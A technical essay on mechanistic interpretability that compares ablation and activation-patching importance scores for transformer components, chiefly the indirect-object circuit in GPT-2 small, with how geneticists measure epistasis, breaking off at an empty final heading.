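# Context-dependent effects and the limits of per-component importance scores in neural networks

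## What a component importance score measures

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Most of it concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next. The model computes the logits using its components, which are separable parts such as attention heads, neurons and whole layers. Even a small model has thousands of components.

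To learn which components matter for some behaviour, researchers remove or replace one component, leave the others alone, and measure how much the output changes. This gives each component a single number, its importance score. But the change in output can depend on what the other components are doing. Geneticists face the same problem with epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others the organism carries.

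### A shared running total

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that much later work on components relies on. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which run side by side and move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. No component overwrites the vector. Each one computes an output from it and adds that output on:

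x_next = x + F(x)

Each component reads a vector x, called the residual stream, and adds F(x) to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added, and later components read only from it. After the last layer, the model rescales this sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

Since the final total is a sum, a researcher who holds the last rescaling fixed can split any logit into contributions, one per component. These contributions are not independent. F is not linear, and its input x already contains the output of every earlier component, so removing an early head removes its own contribution and may also change those of later components.

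Some recent models replace the single total with hyper-connections, a few parallel streams with learned rules for reading, writing and mixing. *GHC* (2026) and *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) both discuss this design and note that frontier language models have adopted it. The experiments in this section use ordinary single-stream transformers.

### Removing a component, or replacing it

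Ablation means replacing a component's output with something that carries no information about the current prompt. The crudest version, zero ablation, replaces the output with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, objected that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the usual output as a constant, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the task. They found the results noisy and instead used mean ablation, which inserts the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. However, the component may never produce that average on real text. Resample ablation avoids this problem by inserting the component's output from another prompt, but the result varies with the prompt drawn. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew from 15 alternative prompts, and they still saw wide variation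 between them.

Activation patching is a more targeted form of replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and concern a landmark, so swapping one component's output between them tests only for what differs, the identity of the landmark.

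The swap can go in either direction. In *noising*, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt, and looks for a drop in performance. In *denoising*, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, restores one component's clean output, and looks for recovery. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) express recovery as the patched result minus the corrupted result, divided by the clean result minus the corrupted result. This fraction is zero if the patch restored nothing and one if it restored everything.

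Noising shows whether a component is necessary in a working model, while denoising shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour in a broken one. The two tests can give different results for the same component. Suppose a later component needs input from both A and B. Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a corrupted run achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted. If the later component needs only one of the two, noising either one alone has no effect, but denoising either one restores the behaviour.

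### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one small model, GPT-2 small, performing one task, indirect object identification (IOI). OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. In the IOI task, the model reads an unfinished sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" and should continue it with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

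The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Anything that raises both logits equally does not change it. Because the logits come from a running total, a component that adds a fixed amount in favour of "Mary" raises the score by about the same amount whatever the score was before. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

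They then worked backwards from the output using path patching, a variant of patching that changes what one component passes to another and leaves the other routes unchanged. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Store information about the first "John" at the token after it |
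| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0, less clearly 0.10 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5 and three others | Send a similar signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads stored |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
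| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter mostly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in a different set-up in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Both drops are remarkably small for the heads that do most of the copying. Such partial recovery after an ablation is an instance of self-repair.

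### From a score to a claim

A typical study begins with a sweep that patches or ablates each head in turn and ranks the heads by score. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its score lay two standard deviations from the average. On IOI, they scored heads by the probability of the right answer. When they corrupted the prompt by exchanging one name for the other, they detected one of the three name movers, neither of the two main duplicate-token heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. When they corrupted the same name with random noise instead, they detected no name movers, one duplicate-token head and two S-inhibition heads. All of these heads belong to the published circuit, so each sweep missed a good part of it, and which part depended on the corruption.

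The researcher uses the ranking to assemble a circuit, a set of components said to carry out the behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this step. Its method starts at the output, tests each incoming connection by patching, keeps the ones that matter, and repeats the test on the components behind them. Shared benchmarks have since made it routine to build circuits from scores. *MIB* (2025) tests how well a method locates the most important subset of components for a task. In the shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants may submit only an importance score for each component, and the organisers judge the scores by the quality of the circuits they yield at various sizes. Patching needs a separate run for each component, and larger models have many more components, so researchers often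 estimate the patching scores with gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares such estimates on Llama 3.1, using tasks that include IOI.

The standard check on a circuit is faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The 26 IOI heads kept 87% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues did not think this check was enough, and their results support that view. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers did comparably well on it. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model would make the two behave differently, and found some that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

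*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), ablates 96 heads across six layers and reports that two heads in layer 22 carry the strongest sycophancy signal. That is a claim about how the model works, but the experiment behind it removed a head on particular prompts while the rest of the model kept running. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets a formal standard for drawing such claims from experiments. Roughly, a simple account of a network is faithful if intervening on the account and on the network gives matching results. Removing each component once tests very few of the possible interventions.

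### What the number describes

Induction head 5.5 signals that a name has been repeated, and that signal affects the answer only through the S-inhibition heads and the name movers after them. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) scored all 144 heads by both noising and denoising on 1,000 pairs of prompts, where each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. Head 5.5 ranked second by noising, but its denoising score was only 0.02 because its signal points to a repeated name, and the corrupted prompts have none.

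Name mover 9.9 had the highest denoising score of any head, 2.58, but its noising score of 0.29 ranked twelfth. Much of its contribution is dispensable in the clean run because of what the other heads are doing.

Each of these numbers is a correct measurement of head 9.9's effect against one fixed background, called a single-reference effect. The background is the intact model for noising and ablation, and the corrupted run for denoising. If a head acts only when an upstream head is active, its score describes both the head and the state of that upstream head, even though the score is reported for one head alone. People disagree about whether to defend the intact model as the right background, average over many backgrounds, or measure the dependence itself.

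### Interaction and its sign

Measuring the dependence between two components A and B takes four runs: both on, A off, B off, and both off. Call the drop in logit difference from the first run the loss. The interaction is then

interaction(A, B) = loss(A and B off) − loss(A off) − loss(B off)

Two idealised pairs fix the sign. In each, the behaviour scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails.

| | Either component suffices | Both components needed |
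|---|---|---|
| Score with both on | 1 | 1 |
| Score with A off | 1 | 0 |
| Score with B off | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both off | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from A, from B, from both | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

A redundant pair of components has a positive interaction, and a pair that works as links in a chain has a negative one. If the losses add, the interaction is zero. Individual scores are misleading for both redundant and chained pairs. Redundant components each score zero even though together they are responsible for the whole effect, while chained components are each credited with all of it, so their scores add up to twice the actual effect.

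The interaction between A and B also equals the loss from removing B when A is already off, minus the loss from removing B when A is on. This form is often more useful. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing backup head 10.2 from the intact model causes a loss of 0.05, while removing it after the name movers are gone causes a loss of 0.31, so the interaction between the head and that group is +0.26. They also measured interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that feed them. All 36 pairs were negative, from almost zero to −0.50, as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads pass on information from the earlier heads.

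Interactions also appear in pairs that no one already suspected. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten IOI heads and found that three of them (name movers 9.9 and 10.0 and previous-token head 4.11) have little effect when patched singly but contribute substantially in pairs. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) studied a model of 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small. It took the first head and the first MLP in each of three circuits, without choosing them for any known relationship, and measured a non-negligible interaction. Three cases are too few to say how common this is.

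Some authors use the formula above but give the result the opposite label, so anyone comparing published figures has to check the labels. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a network that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments, reports two heads whose separate losses sum to 2.24 and whose joint loss is 0.73. The interaction is therefore −1.51, and the study calls the pair strongly redundant because the two kinds of damage overlap. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the word in the same way for a value of −1.81 in a medical language model. On the definition here, neither pair behaves like a head and its backup, since removing one component makes the other matter less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the sign used here for pairs of heads but reverse it for a single head against the rest of the model, where a negative value indicates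 redundancy.

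## How geneticists define and measure epistasis

Epistasis originally meant masking. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the British biologist William Bateson described crosses between grey rabbits and albinos. The first generation was all grey, but when these rabbits bred with one another, their offspring were roughly 9 grey to 3 black to 4 albino. Two independent genes normally give four classes of offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. In these rabbits, one gene determines whether the fur has any pigment, and another determines whether the pigment is grey or black. A rabbit without pigment is white whichever version of the colour gene it carries, so the last two classes look alike and are counted together as 4. Bateson called a factor that stops another from showing its effect "epistatic".

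In *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, Fisher (1918) used the similar word "epistacy" more broadly, for any departure from simple addition when different genes affect the same trait. He was interested in populations, and in the same paper he introduced the term variance for the average squared deviation from the mean. He split the contribution of genes to variance into an additive part and a residue that behaves much like random measurement error. He also warned against speaking loosely of a "percentage of causation", because the phrase hides the difference between an individual and a population.

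### Gene action and population variance

Geneticists distinguish two kinds of epistasis. In functional epistasis, the effect of changing one gene depends on which version of another gene the organism carries. Statistical epistasis is the share of genetic variance in a population that a sum of separate gene effects cannot account for.

In *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, Mackay and Moore (2014) call functional epistasis "biological" and give an example with two genes, A and B. Each gene comes in two versions, and only people with two copies of version 2 at both genes have a high risk of a disease. To put numbers on it, suppose that all of these people fall ill and nobody else does. If version 2 makes up 10% of the copies of gene B in a randomly mating population, 1% of people have two copies of it, so someone with two copies of version 2 of gene A has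 a 1% chance of illness. If version 2 of gene B makes up 70% of the copies, that chance is 49%.

The genes act the same way in both populations, but a study that scored gene A alone would find almost no effect in the first and a major risk factor in the second. Mackay and Moore argue that this is one reason links between genes and diseases sometimes fail to replicate.

### Three measures from the same data

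Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, compared three measures of epistasis developed in different fields and showed that they share one mathematical form. Suppose a protein has two sites, A and B. Each is either wild-type (normal), written 0, or mutated, written 1. Let y10 be the measured trait when only A is mutated, y01 when only B is, and so on.

The *single-reference* measure starts from the wild type:

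effect of A = y10 − y00

epistasis of A and B = (y11 − y01) − (y10 − y00) = y11 − y10 − y01 + y00

This has the same form as the interaction between two components, with changes in place of losses. Biochemists call this set of four measurements a mutant cycle. A third site, C, raises the number of measurements to eight and adds a three-way term, the change in the epistasis of A and B when C is mutated as well:

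epistasis of A, B and C = y111 − y110 − y101 − y011 + y100 + y010 + y001 − y000

The *background-averaged* measure has no privileged starting point. It takes the effect of A in every possible state of the other sites and averages the results. For two sites,

effect of A = ½[(y10 − y00) + (y11 − y01)]

The epistasis of A and B is the same as before, since there is no other site to average over. With three sites there is:

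effect of A = ¼[(y100 − y000) + (y110 − y010) + (y101 − y001) + (y111 − y011)]

epistasis of A and B = ½[(y110 − y100 − y010 + y000) + (y111 − y101 − y011 + y001)]

The three-way term is again the same under both measures.

The last measure is *low-order regression*, which fits a simplified formula to all the data and leaves out the more complicated interactions. Let a, b and c be 0 or 1 according to whether each site is mutated. For two sites, the simplest version is

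y ≈ k + k_A·a + k_B·b

where the k's are the numbers that fit best. For three sites, a regression up to pairs also has terms for a·b, a·c and b·c, but none for a·b·c. It summarises eight measurements in seven coefficients and so loses some information. The other two measures lose none, because they turn eight measurements into eight coefficients, from which one can recover the original data exactly.

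### The Walsh-Hadamard transform

The shared form is the Walsh-Hadamard transform, a fixed table of plus and minus signs. For one site the table has two rows: add the two measurements, or subtract one from the other. Each further site doubles the table's width and height. The new table consists of four copies of the old one, with all the signs reversed in the bottom right copy. For two sites this gives:

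| y00 | y01 | y10 | y11 | Divide the total by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | 4 | Average of all four measurements |
| + | − | + | − | −2 | Background-averaged effect of B |
| + | + | − | − | −2 | Background-averaged effect of A |
| + | − | − | + | 1 | Epistasis of A and B |

Every row uses every measurement. Poelwijk and colleagues obtain the single-reference measure by keeping only the terms for the wild-type background. They obtain the regression by also dropping all terms above a chosen order.

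They compare the single-reference measure to a Taylor expansion, which describes a curve by its height, slope and curvature at one point, and the background-averaged measure to a Fourier expansion, which describes the whole curve as a sum of waves. Writing the two states of a site as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 turns the first expansion into the second, apart from constant factors, because it moves the zero point from the wild type to the middle of all the possible variants.

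### Three mutations in a PDZ domain

Poelwijk and colleagues' main example is a PDZ domain, a part of a protein that grips a short peptide, its ligand. They took two mutations in the domain, H372A and G330T, and one in the ligand, T-2F. The trait is the binding free energy in kilocalories per mole, where a more negative number means tighter binding. The effect of T-2F varies widely:

| Other mutations present | Energy without T-2F | Energy with T-2F | Effect of T-2F |
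|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.17 | −5.96 | +2.22 |
| G330T | −7.58 | −7.70 | −0.12 |
| H372A | −6.13 | −7.67 | −1.54 |
| Both | −6.24 | −8.45 | −2.21 |

(The energies are rounded, which is why the first row is off by 0.01.) T-2F weakens binding to the normal domain and strengthens it by almost the same amount when both other mutations are present. The three measures summarise the eight energies as follows:

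| Term | Single-reference | Background-averaged | Regression up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-2F | 2.22 | −0.41 | 1.80 |
| H372A | 2.05 | 0.23 | 1.63 |
| G330T | 0.59 | −0.51 | 0.17 |
| T-2F and H372A | −3.76 | −2.92 | −2.92 |
| T-2F and G330T | −2.33 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| H372A and G330T | −0.70 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| All three | 1.67 | 1.67 | Left out |

T-2F is the most damaging of the three mutations by the single-reference measure, but its background-averaged effect is close to zero. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that T-2F is not a general determinant of binding strength, because its effect depends on which domain the ligand is paired with. The regression matches the background-averaged measure for pairs of mutations, the highest order it includes, but its single-mutation terms stay close to the single-reference values because it still measures effects relative to the wild type. *How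 To Perform Meaningful Estimates of Genetic Effects* reports the same sensitivity to the choice of reference in data from a breeding experiment, where changing the reference individual could change the size of a genetic effect and even its sign.

An average can hide how much an effect varies between backgrounds. The average effect of T-2F, −0.41, does not describe it well in any of the four backgrounds. Epistasis between H372A and G330T is −0.70 with the normal ligand and +0.96 with the mutated one, so the average is only 0.13, which looks like independence. *Inference of fitness landscapes with heterogeneous patterns of epistasis across sites* (2026) avoids this cancellation by squaring each local coefficient before averaging. For this pair the mean square is about 0.71, and its square root, 0.84, gives the typical size of the interaction. The software described in *Inference and Visualization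 of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* (2026) reports averages of squares alongside the share of variance due to interactions of each order.

### Larger sets of mutations

Poelwijk and colleagues also reanalysed measurements of how four mutations in the Shaker potassium channel, a pore in the cell membrane, affect the free energy of opening the pore. By the single-reference measure, the average size of a term rises with its order, from 6.9 for single mutations to 7.9 for pairs, 11.1 for triples and 19.1 for all four. After averaging over backgrounds, the first three figures fall to between 1.6 and 2.0, and only the four-way term is still large. The averaged figures show more clearly that the four sites work as a unit.

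In *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019) took a red and a blue fluorescent protein that differ by 13 mutations, built all 8,192 possible combinations and measured how brightly each one glowed. In one blue variant, the mutation Y197R lowered brightness by 0.57, from 0.85 to 0.28. If the variant already carried F143S, the same mutation raised brightness by 0.49, so the pair's epistasis was 1.06. Adding a third mutation, V45A, almost eliminated that epistasis.

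Across the whole data set, 260 background-averaged terms were statistically significant, some of them involving seven mutations at once. Those terms reconstructed the 8,192 measurements with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. With the blue parent as the single reference, only 31 terms were significant, and a reconstruction from those had an R² of −0.04, slightly worse than predicting the mean every time.

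Measurement noise probably explains part of this contrast. The background-averaged effect of one mutation among 13 is the mean of 4,096 differences, so if the errors are independent and equally large, its random error is 64 times smaller than that of a single difference. But a single-reference term for many mutations adds up the errors of many measurements without averaging them. With noise-free measurements and every term included, both measures would reproduce the data exactly.

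### Additive, dominance and interaction variance

Plant and animal breeders have a practical reason to think in terms of populations. They want to know how much of an advantage in the parents will reappear in the offspring. For this purpose geneticists split the genetic variance of a trait, V_G, into three parts:

V_G = V_A + V_D + V_I

Most animals have two copies of each gene. Suppose a gene has versions A and a, and that individuals with genotypes aa, Aa and AA have trait values −α, d and +α. If the value rises in equal steps with each copy of A, then d = 0. Otherwise the gene shows dominance. The *additive variance* V_A is the variance that a straight line captures when one plots the trait against the number of copies of A, counting each genotype as often as it occurs. The *dominance variance* V_D is what the line misses at each gene. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture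 of Quantitative Traits*, give the formulas for one gene, where p is the frequency of A and q = 1 − p:

V_A = 2pq[α + d(q − p)]²

V_D = (2pqd)²

For several genes, geneticists add up these contributions. The *interaction variance* V_I is the remaining variance, so it is the statistical form of epistasis. All three parts depend on how common each version of a gene is. If A is completely dominant (d = α) and both versions are equally common, V_A is two thirds of the total. This share approaches one as A becomes rare and zero as A becomes common. Geneticists therefore dispute how much one can infer from a large V_A about how genes act.

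Breeders care most about V_A because a parent passes on only one of its two copies of each gene, chosen at random. An advantage that depends on having two particular copies together, or on a particular combination of genes, is mostly lost in the next generation. The narrow-sense heritability is V_A divided by the total variance of the trait, including the part due to the environment. Multiplying it by the parents' advantage over the herd average predicts their offspring's advantage. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) gives an average heritability of 0.31 for weight gain after weaning in beef cattle. If a breeder selects parents that gained 10 kg more than the average, their calves should gain about 3.1 kg more than the average.

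### Two pairs of components

The same measures apply to the two idealised pairs of network components, the redundant pair (either one suffices) and the dependent pair (it takes both). Averaging over both states of the partner removes the difference between their single-reference losses:

| | Redundant pair | Dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A while B is on | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing A while B is off | 1 | 0 |
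| Background-averaged loss from removing A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Best additive fit (a and b are 1 when on) | 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b | −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b |
| Additive share | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The losses are the same for B. Background-averaged effects alone cannot distinguish a pair of backups from two links in a chain. The additive share, which is the fraction of the variation in output across all four states that a sum of separate effects can account for, is also the same for both pairs. The single-reference effects do differ between the pairs. *Survival of the Curviest* uses such effects to calculate an additive proportion for individuals, which is the sum of the separate changes divided by the joint change. By that definition, the pairs score 0 and 2.

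The additive shares are equal only because the table gives all four states the same weight. If each component is independently on in a fraction p of cases, the additive share is 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) for the redundant pair and 2p/(1 + p) for the dependent pair. When each component is on 90% of the time, the shares are 0.18 and 0.95, although neither mechanism has changed.

Hill and colleagues calculated the equivalent cases for organisms with two copies of each gene, with both versions equally common. V_A was 27% of the genetic variance when either gene sufficed and 57% when both were needed. One dominant copy is enough to switch a gene on, so each gene is on in three quarters of individuals. With p set to 0.75, the formulas above give 40% and 86%. A third of each is dominance variance, which leaves 27% and 57% for V_A.

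Geneticists usually subtract the wild-type value from the mutant value, while the interaction defined earlier counts losses, so the two measures have opposite signs. The redundant pair, for example, has an interaction of +1 but an epistasis of −1. The PDZ figures already have the same sign as the interaction, because a rise in binding energy is a loss of binding strength.

Measured epistasis also depends on the choice of scale. *Epistasis Analysis Goes Genome-Wide* (Zhang, 2017) uses a common definition in which independent effects multiply. It expresses each mutant's trait as a fraction of the wild type's and defines epistasis as the double mutant's value minus the product of the two single mutants' values. Its example is synthetic lethality, where an organism survives the loss of either of two genes but dies if it loses both, often because the genes do similar jobs. This is the redundant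 pair, which scores 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. The dependent pair scores 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, so it looks independent on this scale, although it looked strongly interacting on an additive one.

### From mutations to ablations

The terms of genetics mostly translate simply to neural networks. A site becomes a component, wild type becomes intact, mutated becomes ablated, and the trait becomes the logit difference. The four runs that measure an interaction between two heads form a mutant cycle. Poelwijk and colleagues (2016) point out that measuring departures from independence requires first defining independence. For binding between proteins, the natural definition is that effects add in free energy, which is proportional to the logarithm of a binding constant. A logit difference is also the logarithm of a ratio, between two probabilities, so addition is a sensible starting point. However, a nonlinear relationship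 elsewhere between the components and the output can still produce interactions, which geneticists call global epistasis.

The closest genetic parallel is a laboratory experiment on engineered variants. In *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis*, Faure, Lehner and colleagues (2024) note that researchers can ignore dominance and how common each version of a gene is in such experiments, because they build every variant themselves, use organisms with one copy of each gene and keep conditions almost identical.

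The standard transform allows only two states per site, but Faure and colleagues extend the method to any number. This is useful for neural networks, where a component can be intact, set to zero, set to its average or replaced with its output from another prompt. In one of their examples, two positions in a yeast transfer RNA are normally G and C. Changing the C to A has an effect of −0.14 when the first position is G, −0.67 when it is A and +0.19 when it is T, for an average of −0.21. The positive value makes sense because T and A can pair with each other, as G and C can. An ablation study could average over several kinds of replacement in the same way.

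The number of combinations is a problem in both fields. A typical protein domain has about 150 positions, close to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Averaging over every on-off combination of those heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs. Poelwijk and colleagues (2016) suggest averaging over variants with only a few mutations, but the average then depends on the cutoff. Leaving out the PDZ variant with all three mutations changes the average effect of T-2F from −0.41 to +0.18.

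They also argue that averaging over all combinations of mutations would be a mistake even if it were feasible, because most of the variants would not work at all. An average over all combinations of GPT-2's heads would likewise consist mostly of models with about half their heads missing. For both mutations and ablations, someone has to decide which backgrounds to include.

Biologists can look to nature when deciding how to weight genetic backgrounds, because evolution has produced many related proteins that work. Fisher weighted each background by how common it is, and Faure and colleagues contrast this with the equal weights of the Walsh-Hadamard transform. A trained language model has no such natural population. All its components are on in ordinary use, which amounts to a population with one genotype. *Current Applications of Models of Genetic Effects with Interactions Across the Genome*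 compares fitting a statistical model to such a population to drawing a regression line through one point. A researcher has no variance to divide up until they choose a set of ablated models and weight them. Ablated models also have no offspring, so breeders' reason for caring about the additive part of the variance does not apply.

Another difference is that networks have ordered layers. Geneticists often use masking to work out which gene acts first in a pathway. In a transformer the order is known in advance, and two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other during one pass through that layer. If removing both has a non-additive effect, the interaction must arise in later components or in the final rescaling. The interaction formula is symmetric in A and B and contains none of this information, so researchers have to get it from the architecture.

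The PDZ measurements had standard deviations of up to 0.14, which grew to 0.25 in the three-way term. Repeating an ablation on the same model and prompt, by contrast, gives the same logit difference, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. A single-reference interaction among many heads is therefore as exact as the effect of one head, and averaging over backgrounds is no longer more precise, as it was with the fluorescent proteins. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and replacement values.

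## The case for scores measured in the intact model

The main argument for single-reference scores is that they describe the intact model, which is the one people use. They measure the effect of removing one head while the others keep working. An average over every combination of ablated heads mostly describes models that nobody runs.

This argument applies to denoising as well as to noising and ablation. The background for denoising is the corrupted run, in which the model still has all its components and is only processing a different prompt. As long as that prompt is ordinary text, both the clean run and the corrupted run can occur in normal use.

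Single scores also take little compute to measure. Ablating each head of GPT-2 small in turn takes 144 runs per prompt, while ablating every pair takes another 10,296.

### Prompts, replacement values and output measures

A score has a definite meaning only if the researcher states the prompts, the replacement value and the output measure. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that respond equally to both, such as components that indicate the answer is a country. In the IOI task, replacing "Mary" with "Alice" shows where the model represents the names, while changing the second "John" to a new name shows which components depend on the repetition. The choice of prompts also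 affects how much components appear to interact, since interactions tend to be smaller when the two prompts are similar.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to replace a component's output with its output from another prompt, rather than with zeros or an average, partly because this keeps activations closer to their usual range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score a language model's answers during training), similarly warns about zero ablation. Another option is optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage.

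The choice of output measure can also change a ranking. Adding 2 to one logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so a component that does the same thing every time can get very different scores when measured by probability. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can also mislead. In a corrupted run, the model often gives a wrong answer with high confidence, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They recommend computing several measures and checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

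### Noising and denoising as tests of logic gates

Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results when a later component has two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an AND gate if the later component needs both inputs and an OR gate if it needs only one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER gate, where each input contributes its own amount.

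| Gate | Corrupting A or B alone in a clean run | Restoring A or B alone in a corrupted run | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Breaks the behaviour | Restores nothing | Negative |
| OR | No effect | Restores the behaviour | Positive |
| ADDER | Partial loss | Partial recovery | Zero |

Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate, denoising finds both inputs to an OR gate, and either method finds both inputs to an ADDER. In a transformer, an AND gate might be a head that depends on an earlier head, and an OR gate might be a head and its backup.

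Together, the two scores also measure how much one component's effect depends on another. Denoising A measures its effect while B is corrupted, and noising A measures its effect while B is clean. If nothing else differs between the prompts, the denoising score minus the noising score is the interaction between A and B. In a whole model, the same subtraction gives the interaction between one component and all the others. Name mover 9.9 has a denoising score of 2.58 and a noising score of 0.29, and the difference of +2.29 suggests redundancy.

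A component's depth can also affect whether patching finds it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already reflects the clean outputs of everything before it. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, which may leave out important earlier components.

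Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the gate reading to the connections between components in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if only by denoising, and ADDER if by both. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the predictions about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one changed them very little. For ADDER gates, removing two changed them much more than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role in the published circuit, and the AND gates usually joined heads with different roles.

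The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about the same size. Circuits found using both directions were more complete and less dependent on random seeds than circuits found by noising alone, but no more faithful.

Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they are prone to missing backups. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that backups are usually imperfect. If the rest of the model makes up for 70% of a component's effect, the remaining 30% is often still large enough to notice. Head 9.9's noising score, for example, still ranked twelfth out of 144. But their argument doesn't apply to a perfectly redundant pair, where each component scores zero.

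*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new sets of prompts and control experiments that patch unrelated parts of the model.

### What a single ablation tests

Causal abstraction gives a more formal account of an ablation. Geiger and colleagues describe it with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that is 0 when the component runs normally and 1 when the researcher has ablated it. The output is normal unless the switch is 1 and the input is one that the ablation should affect, in which case the output is degraded in a specified way. For example, a researcher who thinks that a component of an image-captioning network represents dogs would expect ablating it to spoil the captions for pictures of dogs and leave other captions unchanged. The account is correct if the network matches it at both settings of the switch.

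None of the three variables represents the concept or its possible values. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept, and do not show how. The account also has only one switch, so it can't predict the effect of removing a second component. Predicting that would require two switches and four states, the same four that define an interaction.

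Patching fits a different three-variable account, in which the input affects the component and the component affects the output. The total effect is the change in output when one prompt replaces another. The indirect effect is the part of that change that disappears when researchers hold the component at its value from the first prompt. If the component carries the whole effect, the two effects are equal.

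Real components rarely match such accounts exactly, so Geiger and colleagues allow degrees of faithfulness. The researcher chooses how to compare outputs, how to weight each intervention and how to summarise the results. Single-reference scores put all the weight on interventions on one component at a time, while background-averaged scores spread it over many combinations. The theory does not favour either choice, because the right measure, according to Geiger and colleagues, depends on the situation. Researchers can therefore legitimately choose based on how people use the model.

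### Predicting ablations from ordinary runs

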